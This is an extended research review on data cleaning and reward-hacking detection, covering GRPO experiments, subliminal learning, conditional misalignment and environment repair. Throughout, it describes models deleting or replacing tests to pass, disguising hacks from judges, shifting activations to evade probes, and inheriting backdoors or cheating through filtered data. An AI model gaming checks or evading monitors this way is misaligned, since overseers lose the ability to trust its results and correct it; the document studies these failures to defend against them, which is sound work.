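An undetected hack can spread only if the policy sometimes produces it. In the arithmetic task, a batch of about 1,000 attempts would at first have contained around 16 with a deleted check, which gave GRPO plenty to reinforce. They were that common because the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on Khalifa and colleagues' data, in which about 1.2% of the examples were hacks. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models without that fine-tuning, only two learned to hack.

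*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, some trivial and some difficult. Qwen 3 models learned to hack them very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI leaves open how much it helps to remove only the easy opportunities to hack. That may be enough if a model never tries the difficult ones, though a more capable model might find them.

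A developer who discovers a missed hack can add it to the detector, but the model may then find another that the detector misses. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) patched loopholes over 100 rounds in environments about subjects such as drug patents and credit cards, but new loopholes kept appearing. Later exploits often worked the same way as earlier ones but looked more compliant, because many patches addressed an exploit's wording rather than how it worked.

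### Removing a fifth of the hacks from a fixed dataset

Ward and colleagues also tested partial cleaning on training data that the policy hadn't generated. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to imitate transcripts of AI agents doing programming tasks. Half of the transcripts contained hacks, and removing a random 20% of those lowered their share from 50% to 44%. The models trained on the full set and on the partially cleaned set both hacked on more than about 5% of 99 new tasks. The model trained with all the hacks removed hacked on fewer than that.

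This looks like an ordinary case of a detector that finds too few hacks. The remaining hacks were a random sample of the originals, and a model that imitates fixed transcripts gains no reward by switching to another kind of hack. One training run per method and a few test tasks aren't enough to measure precisely how much removing a fifth of the hacks helped.

Even full cleaning only kept the model from learning to hack more. When the prompt explicitly told the model to look for exploits, it hacked on about 30% of tasks after full cleaning, roughly the same as before training.

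The contrast with the arithmetic task could be due to the fixed transcripts or to the random misses. Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiments separate these two causes better. With the same kind of detector and moderate detection rates, GRPO produced far more deception than DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers.

### Random and systematic misses

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic scoring, calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is actually correct, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can learn to produce that property, but it cannot cause a random error.

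If the scorer passes wrong answers at a rate ρ₊ and fails right ones at a rate ρ₋, both at random, the difference in expected reward between right and wrong answers is

1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

Random errors shrink this difference, as random label flips do with preference pairs, but right answers still earn more as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic errors can slow training, stop its progress early or make it collapse, depending on the type of error, and that the overall error rate doesn't predict which will happen.

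In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared random and systematic detector errors. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that ran the tests. They used two real detectors, a language model acting as judge and a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations). They also simulated detectors by flipping some of the true labels at random. Each setting had ten training runs.

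Most runs with a real detector still ended in hacking. Simulated detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or outperformed real ones of similar or higher accuracy. Of the real detectors, the judge was 86% accurate before training and the probe 76%. The policies learned to evade the real detectors, so the detectors' accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well they would work.

Accuracy combines missed hacks and false positives, and the real detectors missed a larger share of hacks than their overall error rates would imply. Comparing expected rewards accounts for both kinds of error. Code that runs earns 0.5, passing the tests earns another 3, and a response flagged as a hack loses 3. Wong and colleagues assume that honest attempts succeed 35% of the time around when hacking starts to rise sharply. With the 90% detector, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average, and an honest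 attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. The other rows extend Wong and colleagues' calculation and treat the real detectors' errors as random.

| Detector | Hacks detected | Honest attempts marked | Expected reward, hack | Expected reward, honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
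| Judge, before training | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe, before training | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The probe missed so many hacks that hacking would have earned more reward than honest work even if the probe's misses had been random. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about systematic errors, and the judge's results are more informative. On these figures, the expected reward for hacking was barely higher than for honest work under the judge, but more than twice as high under the 70% detector. Even so, the judge did not work clearly better than that detector, as it should have if its errors had been random.

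A comparison between two judges supports the same conclusion. Before training, the judge in the table and a more capable one, GLM 5.1, were almost equally accurate, at 86% and 85%. The policy trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for the policy trained with the judge in the table.

For a detector with random errors and accuracy a, the same calculation gives a simple condition. If honest attempts succeed at a rate s and the penalty equals the reward for passing, honest work pays better when

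a > 1 − s/2

At s = 35%, the detector has to be more than 82.5% accurate. The required accuracy is lower for easier problems, and models trained on them did hack less often. But this was also true without a detector, where 60% of runs on the easiest problems ended in hacking compared with 100% on the hardest, so the calculation can't fully explain the difference.

A larger penalty also lowers the accuracy the detector needs. If the detector were 70% accurate and its errors were random, a penalty of about 4.9 would make honest work earn as much reward as hacking. In practice, though, doubling the penalty and scaling it to the probe's score led to collapse in 40% of runs, with the policy giving only wrong answers. Small penalties had no useful effect. With half the usual penalty and the probe's detection rate, a hack would still earn a reward of about 2.7, compared with 1.4 for an honest attempt.

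Wong and colleagues also dropped marked attempts instead of penalising them. Interventions that changed the reward less, including dropping, were generally less effective at preventing hacking. This fits the earlier calculation, in which dropping only slows the growth of hacks that the detector sometimes misses. Even when they dropped every attempt that met the definition of a hack, four runs in ten still showed hacking.

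### Full cleaning and better filters

Removing all the hacks from the fine-tuning data can keep a model from hacking later. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions to the arithmetic task that OpenAI's o4-mini had written and that had passed the tests. Nearly 190 of them were hacks. After reinforcement learning, the most susceptible model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacked on more than 96% of its attempts. When they removed all the hacks before fine-tuning, the rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of the problems without hacking, the best result of any method they tried.

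Penalties also worked when the detector could catch every hack. Every hack in this task changes the test, the given numbers or the target, which the model should leave alone, so a simple comparison with the original files can find them all. Khalifa and colleagues subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 for a detected hack. The largest penalty worked best even though a hack still earned 0.25, presumably because the model could earn more by solving problems. All three penalties kept hacking below 20% while honest performance continued to improve.

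Another of their experiments suggests that the effect of partial cleaning before reinforcement learning depends on the model. They fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Going from 20% to 5% is like finding three quarters of the hacks and replacing them with honest solutions. For Llama-3.2-3B, this only delayed the rise in hacking, which reached about 80% either way. Qwen2.5-3B ended up hacking about 19% of the time when 5% of the examples were hacks, and roughly 45% to 52% of the time when 10% or 20% were.

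Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of hacks matters, whereas Souly and colleagues found that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents is enough. But Khalifa and colleagues' datasets all had 2,000 examples, so the number of hacks rose with the share, and the experiment can't show which one mattered.

Detectors with unknown weaknesses can also keep working during training. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), penalties based on two detectors that read the model's activations kept hacking low in all three runs. After training, the detectors still marked nearly all the hacks in a set of 553 labelled responses, with few false alarms. However, the same responses were used before and after training, so the test shows that the detectors still recognised known hacks but can't show whether the policy had found new ones.

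In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) filtered attempts between two stages of training. Their detector computes how training on an attempt would change the model's parameters and compresses the result into a short list of numbers, called a fingerprint. It then sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. A strong language model, used in place of a human expert, checks 16 attempts from each cluster to identify which one contains the hacks.

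The researchers began reinforcement learning on data with loopholes and stopped before hacking took over. In the mathematics and programming data, the loophole was a hint that leaked the answer. In the logic data, the model could guess among a few options. The researchers then sampled new attempts, kept those with correct final answers, filtered them, and fine-tuned the model on the attempts that passed the filter. The comparison filter, TRACE, cuts the model's reasoning short and checks whether the model can already give the right answer.

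| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| More reinforcement learning, no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuning after TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning after fingerprint filtering | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |

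For mathematics and programming, the figures count only answers that stayed correct when the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one. Fingerprint filtering, though imperfect, gave the best result of any filter on all three tasks. In mathematics, 88% of the attempts it kept passed this check, compared with 71% for TRACE. Its results were still considerably worse than those from training without the loophole. The researchers also filtered only once, on a fixed set of attempts, so the policy had no chance to adapt to the filter over many updates.

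The programming results depended heavily on the filter. Fine-tuning after TRACE filtering left the model below its starting point and about level with random selection, so by this measure TRACE filtering didn't help. It may also have done harm by making the model rely more on leaked answers. When the prompt leaked the correct answer, the model was right 67% of the time after TRACE filtering, compared with 55% after random selection and 33% after fingerprint filtering.

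## Data that pass a correct filter and still teach the behaviour

In the earlier cases, the damage mostly came from flaws the detector missed or sound examples it removed. But a filter can classify every example correctly and still pass data that teach the unwanted behaviour, because it checks only part of what the model learns from. A filter for reward hacks may check the final code but not the reasoning that led to it. A filter for harmful answers usually checks them one at a time, while the model also learns from what they have in common.

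### Honest solutions with reasoning about the tests

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues used programming problems that each came with one wrong test. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong test's input as a special case, which counted as a hack. When a system prompt told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, it hacked 28% of the time.

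They then selected honest solutions from ten attempts at each problem and used a language model judge to remove any remaining hacks. They found two or three more by hand that the judge had missed, and removed those too. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples without the system prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before training. When the researchers left the system prompt in the training data, the model hacked less often than before training.

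A few overlooked hacks probably don't explain the rise. It first appeared in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked either an honest program or a special-cased one, so telling them apart didn't require a judge.

The reasoning in the examples explains this better. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered building a workaround for the wrong test, then wrote a correct program. The filter correctly passed this program, but training on the example makes reasoning about such workarounds more likely.

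A simple calculation shows how honest examples can then increase hacking. Let m be the share of attempts in which a model reasons about passing the tests, a its hack rate when it does, and b its hack rate when it doesn't. The overall hack rate is

H = ma + (1 − m)b

Suppose that training moves m towards the 50% in the examples and lowers both a and b, because every example ends honestly:

| | m | a | b | Hack rate |
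|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that seldom thinks about tests, before training | 10% | 40% | 2% | 5.8% |
| Model that often thinks about tests, before training | 90% | 40% | 2% | 36.2% |
| Either model after training | 50% | 25% | 1% | 13.0% |

Training on the same honest solutions from GPT-4o-mini increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high hack rates.

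Readers of the experiment proposed another explanation, that the filter changed the mix of problems. If it removed the problems that are easy to hack, the remaining examples would show the model talking about tests mainly on problems that are hard to hack. Choosing from ten attempts limits this effect. Even if the model hacks a problem 80% of the time, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one of ten attempts is honest, so most such problems would stay in the data. The mix of problems also can't by itself explain why hacking fell when the system prompt stayed in.

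The solutions may also carry traces of the system prompt that no reader could recognise. Such traces should mainly affect models that share a base model (the model before fine-tuning) with the one that wrote the solutions. But every model tested hacked more after training without the system prompt than after training with it, so hidden traces can't be the whole explanation. They may be part of it, because the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the solutions.

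Training on the programs without the reasoning would help separate these explanations. If the effect disappeared, the reasoning would be the likely cause. Azarbal agreed that this test would be valuable but hadn't run it. Azarbal predicted that halving the share of traces that mention tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models.

Filtering helped in this experiment, since training on hacks without the system prompt produced the most hacking, but it didn't keep the model from getting worse. Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. It requires a developer to generate data under one prompt and train under a more innocent one, and they tested it only on this type of programming problem.

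### Dropping the hacks but keeping the attempts

A filter can also miss harmful data because its definition of the flaw is too narrow, even if it applies that definition correctly. Wong and colleagues give this explanation for why four runs in ten still showed hacking after they had dropped every hack. They counted a response as a hack only if it successfully replaced the function that ran the tests and didn't also solve the problem. Failed attempts to hack therefore stayed in training, as did correct solutions that replaced the function unnecessarily. In a run they examined closely, these two kinds made up most of the remaining responses.

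Dropping only the successful hacks can make replacing the function look like a sign of a good solution. Suppose that 35% of responses solve the problem, whether or not they replace the function. Of 100 responses that replace it, 35 are then correct and 65 are wrong. If 55 of the wrong ones succeed as hacks and the researchers drop them, 45 responses remain:

| Responses kept in training | Correct | Average reward |
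|---|---|---|
| Function replaced | 35 of 45 (78%) | 2.83 |
| Function left alone | 35 of 100 (35%) | 1.55 |

The averages use the task's usual rewards, 0.5 for running and 3 more for passing. GRPO would therefore make replacing the function more common, even though successful hacks never earn a reward. Many of the extra replacements would be hacks, because most responses don't solve the problem.

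Wong and colleagues didn't make this calculation. They point out that the attempts left in training are closely related to the hacks, and that without a penalty the policy never learns that hacking is bad. Either explanation is a reason to drop every response that replaces the function, whatever its result, though this would also remove some correct solutions. In their other two tasks, they used dropping with a deliberately oversensitive detector, so that it would catch attempts as well as hacks.

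### Preferences carried by lists of numbers

In the examples so far, a person who looked for the right thing could have found the problem. Finding it is much harder with subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. They use a system prompt to make one model, the teacher, love an animal, such as the owl, and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest, without the system prompt. The student often comes to prefer the same animal.

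How strong the effect is depends heavily on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that loved cats. When training could change all the parameters freely, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. They also used LoRA, a cheaper and very common method that keeps each weight matrix W fixed and learns a simple correction to it:

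W_new = W + BA

B and A are thin matrices, and their width, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. With rank 1, the student named the cat 87% of the time.

Penalties that keep the parameters close to their starting values also strengthened the effect. So did additional number lists, but repeating the same lists did not. Developers use restrictions like these penalties partly to keep fine-tuning from changing a model's other behaviour, so they would want the opposite result. Feng and colleagues suspect that the restrictions favour simple solutions and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to predict its numbers. For each method, they reported the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so the figures don't show how large the effect usually is.

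Students can also inherit more serious traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher's activations so that it cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the board position. They then trained students on 100,000 number lists that the teacher had generated. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that didn't cheat.

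A backdoor also passed to students. The teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, and the students did so for 23.5% of such prompts and for none of the others. In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the next token, which contain more information than the numbers. Students trained on only the numbers needed 50 times as many lists, and at the peak they answered 17.0% of prompts with a woman's name in French. Dubiński and colleagues regard their results as proof that such transfer is possible but don't claim to know how often it happens in ordinary development.

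*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misaligned behaviour can pass from a teacher model to a student model even when the student writes all the text and the teacher only scores it. Filtering the text for the teacher's influence would be difficult, because the influence is in the scores.

### Why the base model matters

A simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' theoretical analysis explains how numbers can carry a preference for owls. Suppose the teacher differs from its base model by a small change in parameters, Δ_T. On any input, its output then differs from the base model's by about JΔ_T, where J contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. A student that starts from the same base model and takes one small training step towards the teacher's output, under squared loss, changes by

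Δ_S = γJᵀJΔ_T

where γ is the step size. Multiplying the two changes gives

Δ_S · Δ_T = γ|JΔ_T|² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it, whatever the input is about. This doesn't guarantee that it picks up any particular trait. If the student starts from a different base model, its derivatives differ, and the gap between its output and the teacher's is mostly unrelated to owls.

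Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models. Dubiński and colleagues trained one model on text by another that was good at counting letters. The trained model's accuracy was 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked for weaker effects by running thousands of small experiments with different settings. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

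| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

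Even the last row is well above chance, so a shared base model isn't strictly necessary, but using a teacher with a different base model would greatly reduce the risk. The weak transfer between models also makes Azarbal and colleagues' comparison slightly less conclusive, because hidden traces might have had some effect on the other models too.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the trait as a direction in the model's activations that the student learns to add. Shifting a model's activations in the matching direction made it better at predicting numbers from a teacher with the trait. This improvement was less reliable when the numbers came from a different model. Shifting activations couldn't produce some preferences, such as those for raccoons and giraffes, and these didn't pass to students either.

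Tang and colleagues also tested which feature of the numbers carries the preference. They replaced every number in a set of lists with a random one, keeping each number about as common as in the teacher's lists. In the Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, which means that much of the signal was in how often each number occurred. A filter that reads one list at a time can't detect these frequencies, because no single list is unusual. In the OLMo models, only 5% to 36% remained, so most of the signal was in something else.

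Selection alone can create such a signal, without any teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on lists of uniformly random numbers. They estimated how training on each number would affect a model's choice of favourite animal, then left out the numbers that made a chosen animal, such as the elephant, less likely. This changed which animal the models named. The result is preliminary, and different models responded to different numbers. Long and Paulo also selected the numbers to produce this effect, which an ordinary filter would produce only by accident.

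Some results that resemble subliminal learning come from an imperfect filter. In an experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a particular preference answered ordinary requests, and a judge given that preference removed answers that hinted at it. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, including some whose base models differed from the teacher's. Feng and colleagues describe later work in which judges and human readers could often identify the preference from those remaining answers, so the filter had missed some evidence of it.

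### Misbehaviour that appears only in some contexts

Whether a test reveals an inherited trait can depend on the prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, with Qwen's usual system prompt in the training data. The student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers about favourite animals when tested with the same system prompt, but in only about 13% without one, not far above the 9% before training. A developer who tests without the system prompt used in training could easily miss the effect. The paper's title goes too far, since Tang and colleagues produced subliminal learning without LoRA.

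The same can happen with training data that people can read. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned misbehaviour from narrow examples. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code, for instance, can also make it praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. In one of their datasets, users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, and the answers supplied it. A filter that judges each answer in light of the request could correctly pass all of them. GPT-4.1 trained on these examples gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers presented the same questions as material for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect, with 0.3% of its answers misaligned.

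Another dataset combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers to personal questions, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each of the 90 answers was harmless on its own but matched a fact about Adolf Hitler, and the questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. After training on this dataset, GPT-4.1 said it was Hitler 31% of the time when asked for its name in that format, but otherwise behaved normally. A filter would have to compare the answers with one another to detect whom they describe.

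Diluting bad examples with good ones can hide misbehaviour too. The researchers trained models on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked them eight general questions, with and without a system prompt telling them to format their answers as Python code.

| Model | Misaligned answers, no system prompt, any mix up to 90% insecure code | With coding prompt, 20% insecure code | With coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
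|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Reducing insecure code from 90% to 20% of a fixed-size dataset means replacing 78% of the insecure examples with harmless ones. For GPT-4o, this barely reduced misbehaviour under the coding prompt, and a developer who tested without that prompt would have seen almost no misbehaviour at either percentage. On a few questions, a mix with less insecure code produced more misaligned answers than one with more, so partial cleaning could make a model worse on those questions.

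A model can also learn from its training data to limit its misbehaviour to one subject. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other recipe was safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. But when a prompt about being bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

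Further training on good examples worked better than mixing. After GPT-4o had been trained on insecure code alone, training it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation reduced misaligned answers to almost zero without the coding prompt and to 0.41% with it. The remaining misaligned answers came mainly from two of the eight questions.

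## How to clean data when the detector misses some flaws

### Estimating the number of missed flaws

Before choosing how to clean, a developer needs a rough idea of how much the detector misses. The most direct way to find out is to inspect a random sample of the examples it passed. If 98,700 examples passed and 200 of them are flawed, a sample of 1,000 would contain two flaws on average, and about 13% of such samples would contain none. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 20, enough to estimate the total at 200, give or take 40. Inspection takes more work when flaws are rare, but it may turn up a kind of flaw nobody had thought of.

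Developers can also plant flaws and count how many the detector finds. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds loopholes to text games, such as a hidden file containing the solution, so that software can record when a model uses one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does the same for command-line tasks. Both measure how often models hack, but their records would also let developers measure what share of those hacks a detector catches. The detector may catch a different share of other kinds of hack. The records can also mislead, because a model may open the hidden file while exploring rather than to cheat.

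Comparing two detectors requires no planted flaws. Suppose that detector A finds 200 flawed examples and detector B finds 150, with 60 in common. A found 60 of B's 150, or 40%. If A finds 40% of all flaws, its 200 finds imply a total of 500:

total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 200 × 150 / 60 = 500

Together the detectors found 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 flaws, so about 210 remain. The method dates from 1896, when Petersen used it to estimate the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) applies it to literature searches and calculates the uncertainty of the estimate. For these counts, the paper's formulas give an average of 221 missed flaws with a standard deviation of about 45, so anything from 130 to 310 is plausible.

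The calculation assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If the data also contained 300 flaws that neither detector could recognise, the three counts would stay the same and the estimate would still be 210 remaining flaws, but the true number would be 510. The estimate is also too low, though by less, when flaws that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other, because both detectors then find mostly the easy flaws and their results overlap more.

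*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) provides an example of this. Claude Sonnet 5.5 searched 49 programming tasks for wrong solutions that would still pass the tests. Three runs found such solutions for 28, 29 and 28 tasks, which came to 35 different tasks in all. Rajan's counts imply that two runs shared about 24 tasks on average. The formula then gives an estimated total of 34, fewer than the runs had already found.

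Different language models can miss the same flaws too. When Wong and colleagues trained policies against one judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. Stronger judges or better prompts might have done better, but it is probably safer to pair a language model judge with a rule or a person than with another language model.

False positives make the estimate too high. If A found every flaw but only 80% of B's marks were right, the formula would overstate the total by a quarter. People should check the marked examples before counting them. The estimate is also too high when two detectors specialise in different flaws. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a count of citations by label and by name. Authors need only one of the two, so only 21% of the citations found by label were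 also found by name, and this raised the estimate.

### Repairing the source

If flaws come from a faulty test or a leaked answer, fixing that source can prevent even the flaws a detector would miss. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), an October report on two large language models, describes how the company did this for reinforcement learning.

In many of the programming tasks, the model has to fix a bug that the software's developers have already fixed. In early experiments, the model sometimes looked up the published fix, for example by installing a newer version of the software and copying from it. Xiaomi deleted later versions from each project's history, removed logs and leftover files that could reveal the answer, and restricted network access.

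An AI agent then searched the cleaned environments for exploits. It found many that Xiaomi hadn't seen in training and that the cleanup had missed. Xiaomi kept fixing the exploits and rerunning the agent until it found no successful exploit in any environment.

Xiaomi also checked the tests. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent compared the attempts with the task description, looking for wrong solutions that passed and correct ones that failed. If a task had a reference solution, its tests had to give the same results in eight reruns.

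During training, a grading model set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero, and the logged share of such hacks stayed below 2%. In a batch of about 25,000 attempts, that could still be up to about 500 hacks. The figure excludes hacks the grader missed, so it can't show whether the policy had switched to those. Grading took 12.7% of the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for the larger model, or about $330,000, but this also covered ranking solutions by quality. Xiaomi reports no comparison with training on the uncleaned environments, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

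A search that finds no more exploits may have missed some that a stronger model would find. In Rajan's audit, the older Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 22% of the tasks, while Sonnet 5.5 found them for 58% on average. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports exploits in 22% of 1,860 command-line tasks and notes that blocking one can leave others open. Repeated rounds of attack and repair can still help a lot. According to Rajan, that paper's method reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate in attacking the Terminal-Bench benchmark from 69.9% to 12.1%.

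Repairs can introduce new faults. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct solution. A language model judge classified seven tasks as repaired, but only one was. Rajan therefore recommends running every new test on the correct solution, which should pass, and on the exploit, which should fail. Checking the original 49 tasks by running programs cost only $14.36 in model fees.

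Human repair takes longer. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, spent 404 engineering hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes each. Rajan's attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

Faulty tests also let flawed examples into fixed datasets. Rajan used models to review 873 solutions that had passed their tests, all from a dataset used to train a coding model, and found that between 6.4% and 10.5% were wrong, depending on the reviewing model. One wrong solution detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table. Anyone reusing such a dataset can run stricter tests on it before training.

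### Deleting, reviewing or giving less weight

Some flaws usually survive the repairs, so the developer still needs a detector and a threshold. Let h be the harm from keeping a flawed example, v the value of a sound one, and q the probability that a given example is flawed. Deleting the example pays when

qh > (1 − q)v, which means q > v / (v + h)

If a flawed example does nine times as much harm as a sound example does good, the developer should delete everything with more than a 10% chance of being flawed. Near that threshold, deletion removes nine sound examples for every flawed one. The rule assumes that each example affects the model separately, so it doesn't suit backdoors.

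Human review is most useful close to the threshold, where a better estimate of q could change the decision. It is also worthwhile when a detector finds errors in only one direction, such as labels that wrongly favour short answers, because deleting only those errors can bias the data. Giving suspicious examples less weight makes sense when the detector can't distinguish errors from rare but valid cases, such as unusual measurements of materials.

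In reinforcement learning, Wong and colleagues recommend setting the detector's threshold low enough to catch most hacks, even if it also flags many honest attempts. Dropping an honest attempt mainly wastes the computing time spent on it, but penalising it also discourages honest work.

When the detector is a probe, Wong and colleagues recommend dropping the attempts it marks, even though penalising them generally prevented more hacking. Under penalties, policies learned to shift their internal activations so that the probe no longer recognised their hacks, and such shifts could also mislead other tools that read the activations. The researchers found no such shift when they dropped the attempts instead.

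Dropping data did not help when the detector was a language model judge, and the recommended remedy in that case is a more capable judge. Policies trained against a judge had learned to make hacks look innocent. A block of explanation followed the code in 29% of hacks when the judge penalised hacking, compared with 5% when there was no judge.

Wong and colleagues tried their advice on two other tasks. A model giving medical advice could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion, and a model writing biographies could earn reward by inventing facts. The improved versions used a lower threshold and easier problems. Those with probes also used dropping, and those with judges used a stronger model as the judge. The table shows how much hacking changed compared with training without a detector.

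| Task | Detector | Original version | Improved version, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical advice | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

In both medical results, hacking fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The biography probe detected 68% of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. With that probe, dropping and easier problems made hacking slightly worse, so the advice doesn't always work.

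### Confining what the model learns from flaws

Gradient routing keeps the detected flaws in training but controls which parameters they update. In the version by Ward and colleagues, the developer freezes the original model and adds two small sets of new neurons to every layer, one to keep and one to delete after training. The policy generates its attempts with both sets switched on, and the detector's output determines which neurons each attempt updates.

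| Training material | Permanent neurons | Removable neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked attempts | Normal update | Normal update |
| Marked attempts | No update | Double update |
| Separate tasks without loopholes | Normal update | Switched off |

Doubling the update makes up for the learning that the permanent neurons miss, so the policy picks up detected hacks about as fast as it would otherwise. Training on the separate tasks gets the model to work without the removable neurons.

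With routing, the detector never changes the reward. In the earlier example, two honest attempts and two hacks all passed the tests, and penalizing the detected hack reinforced the missed one. Routing leaves all four scores at 1, so no attempt is above average and the update reinforces nothing. But if one of the honest attempts fails, the missed hack scores above average and updates both sets of neurons. Routing therefore doesn't directly stop the permanent neurons from learning missed hacks.

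The method still worked well on the arithmetic task where penalties had moved the policy to an undetected hack. Before the researchers deleted the removable neurons, the policy replaced the test on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it hacked on 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. On problems that allowed no hacking, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than at the start. When every attempt updated both sets of neurons, the policy still hacked on about 22% of attempts after one set was deleted, so adding and deleting neurons isn't enough without the routing.

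Ward and colleagues also used routing when training a model to imitate transcripts of programming agents, with only a fifth of the hacks marked. When a prompt told the finished model to look for exploits, it hacked on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on fully cleaned data hacked on about 30%. Both models solved about the same number of tasks without hacking. The researchers note that a developer may not want a model that ignores such an instruction. Without the prompt, most methods had similarly low hacking rates.

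They offer three possible reasons why routing also reduces undetected hacks:

- The policy already earns reward from detected hacks, so it gains little by switching to others.
- The removable neurons may make undetected hacks more likely too, which leaves less for the permanent neurons to learn. In imitation training, the push towards a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives it. If the removable neurons raise p from 0.1 to 0.9, the push shrinks to a ninth.
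- The removable neurons may already represent something common to many hacks. An update from a missed hack then strengthens that representation instead of creating a new one in the permanent neurons. The researchers call this absorption.

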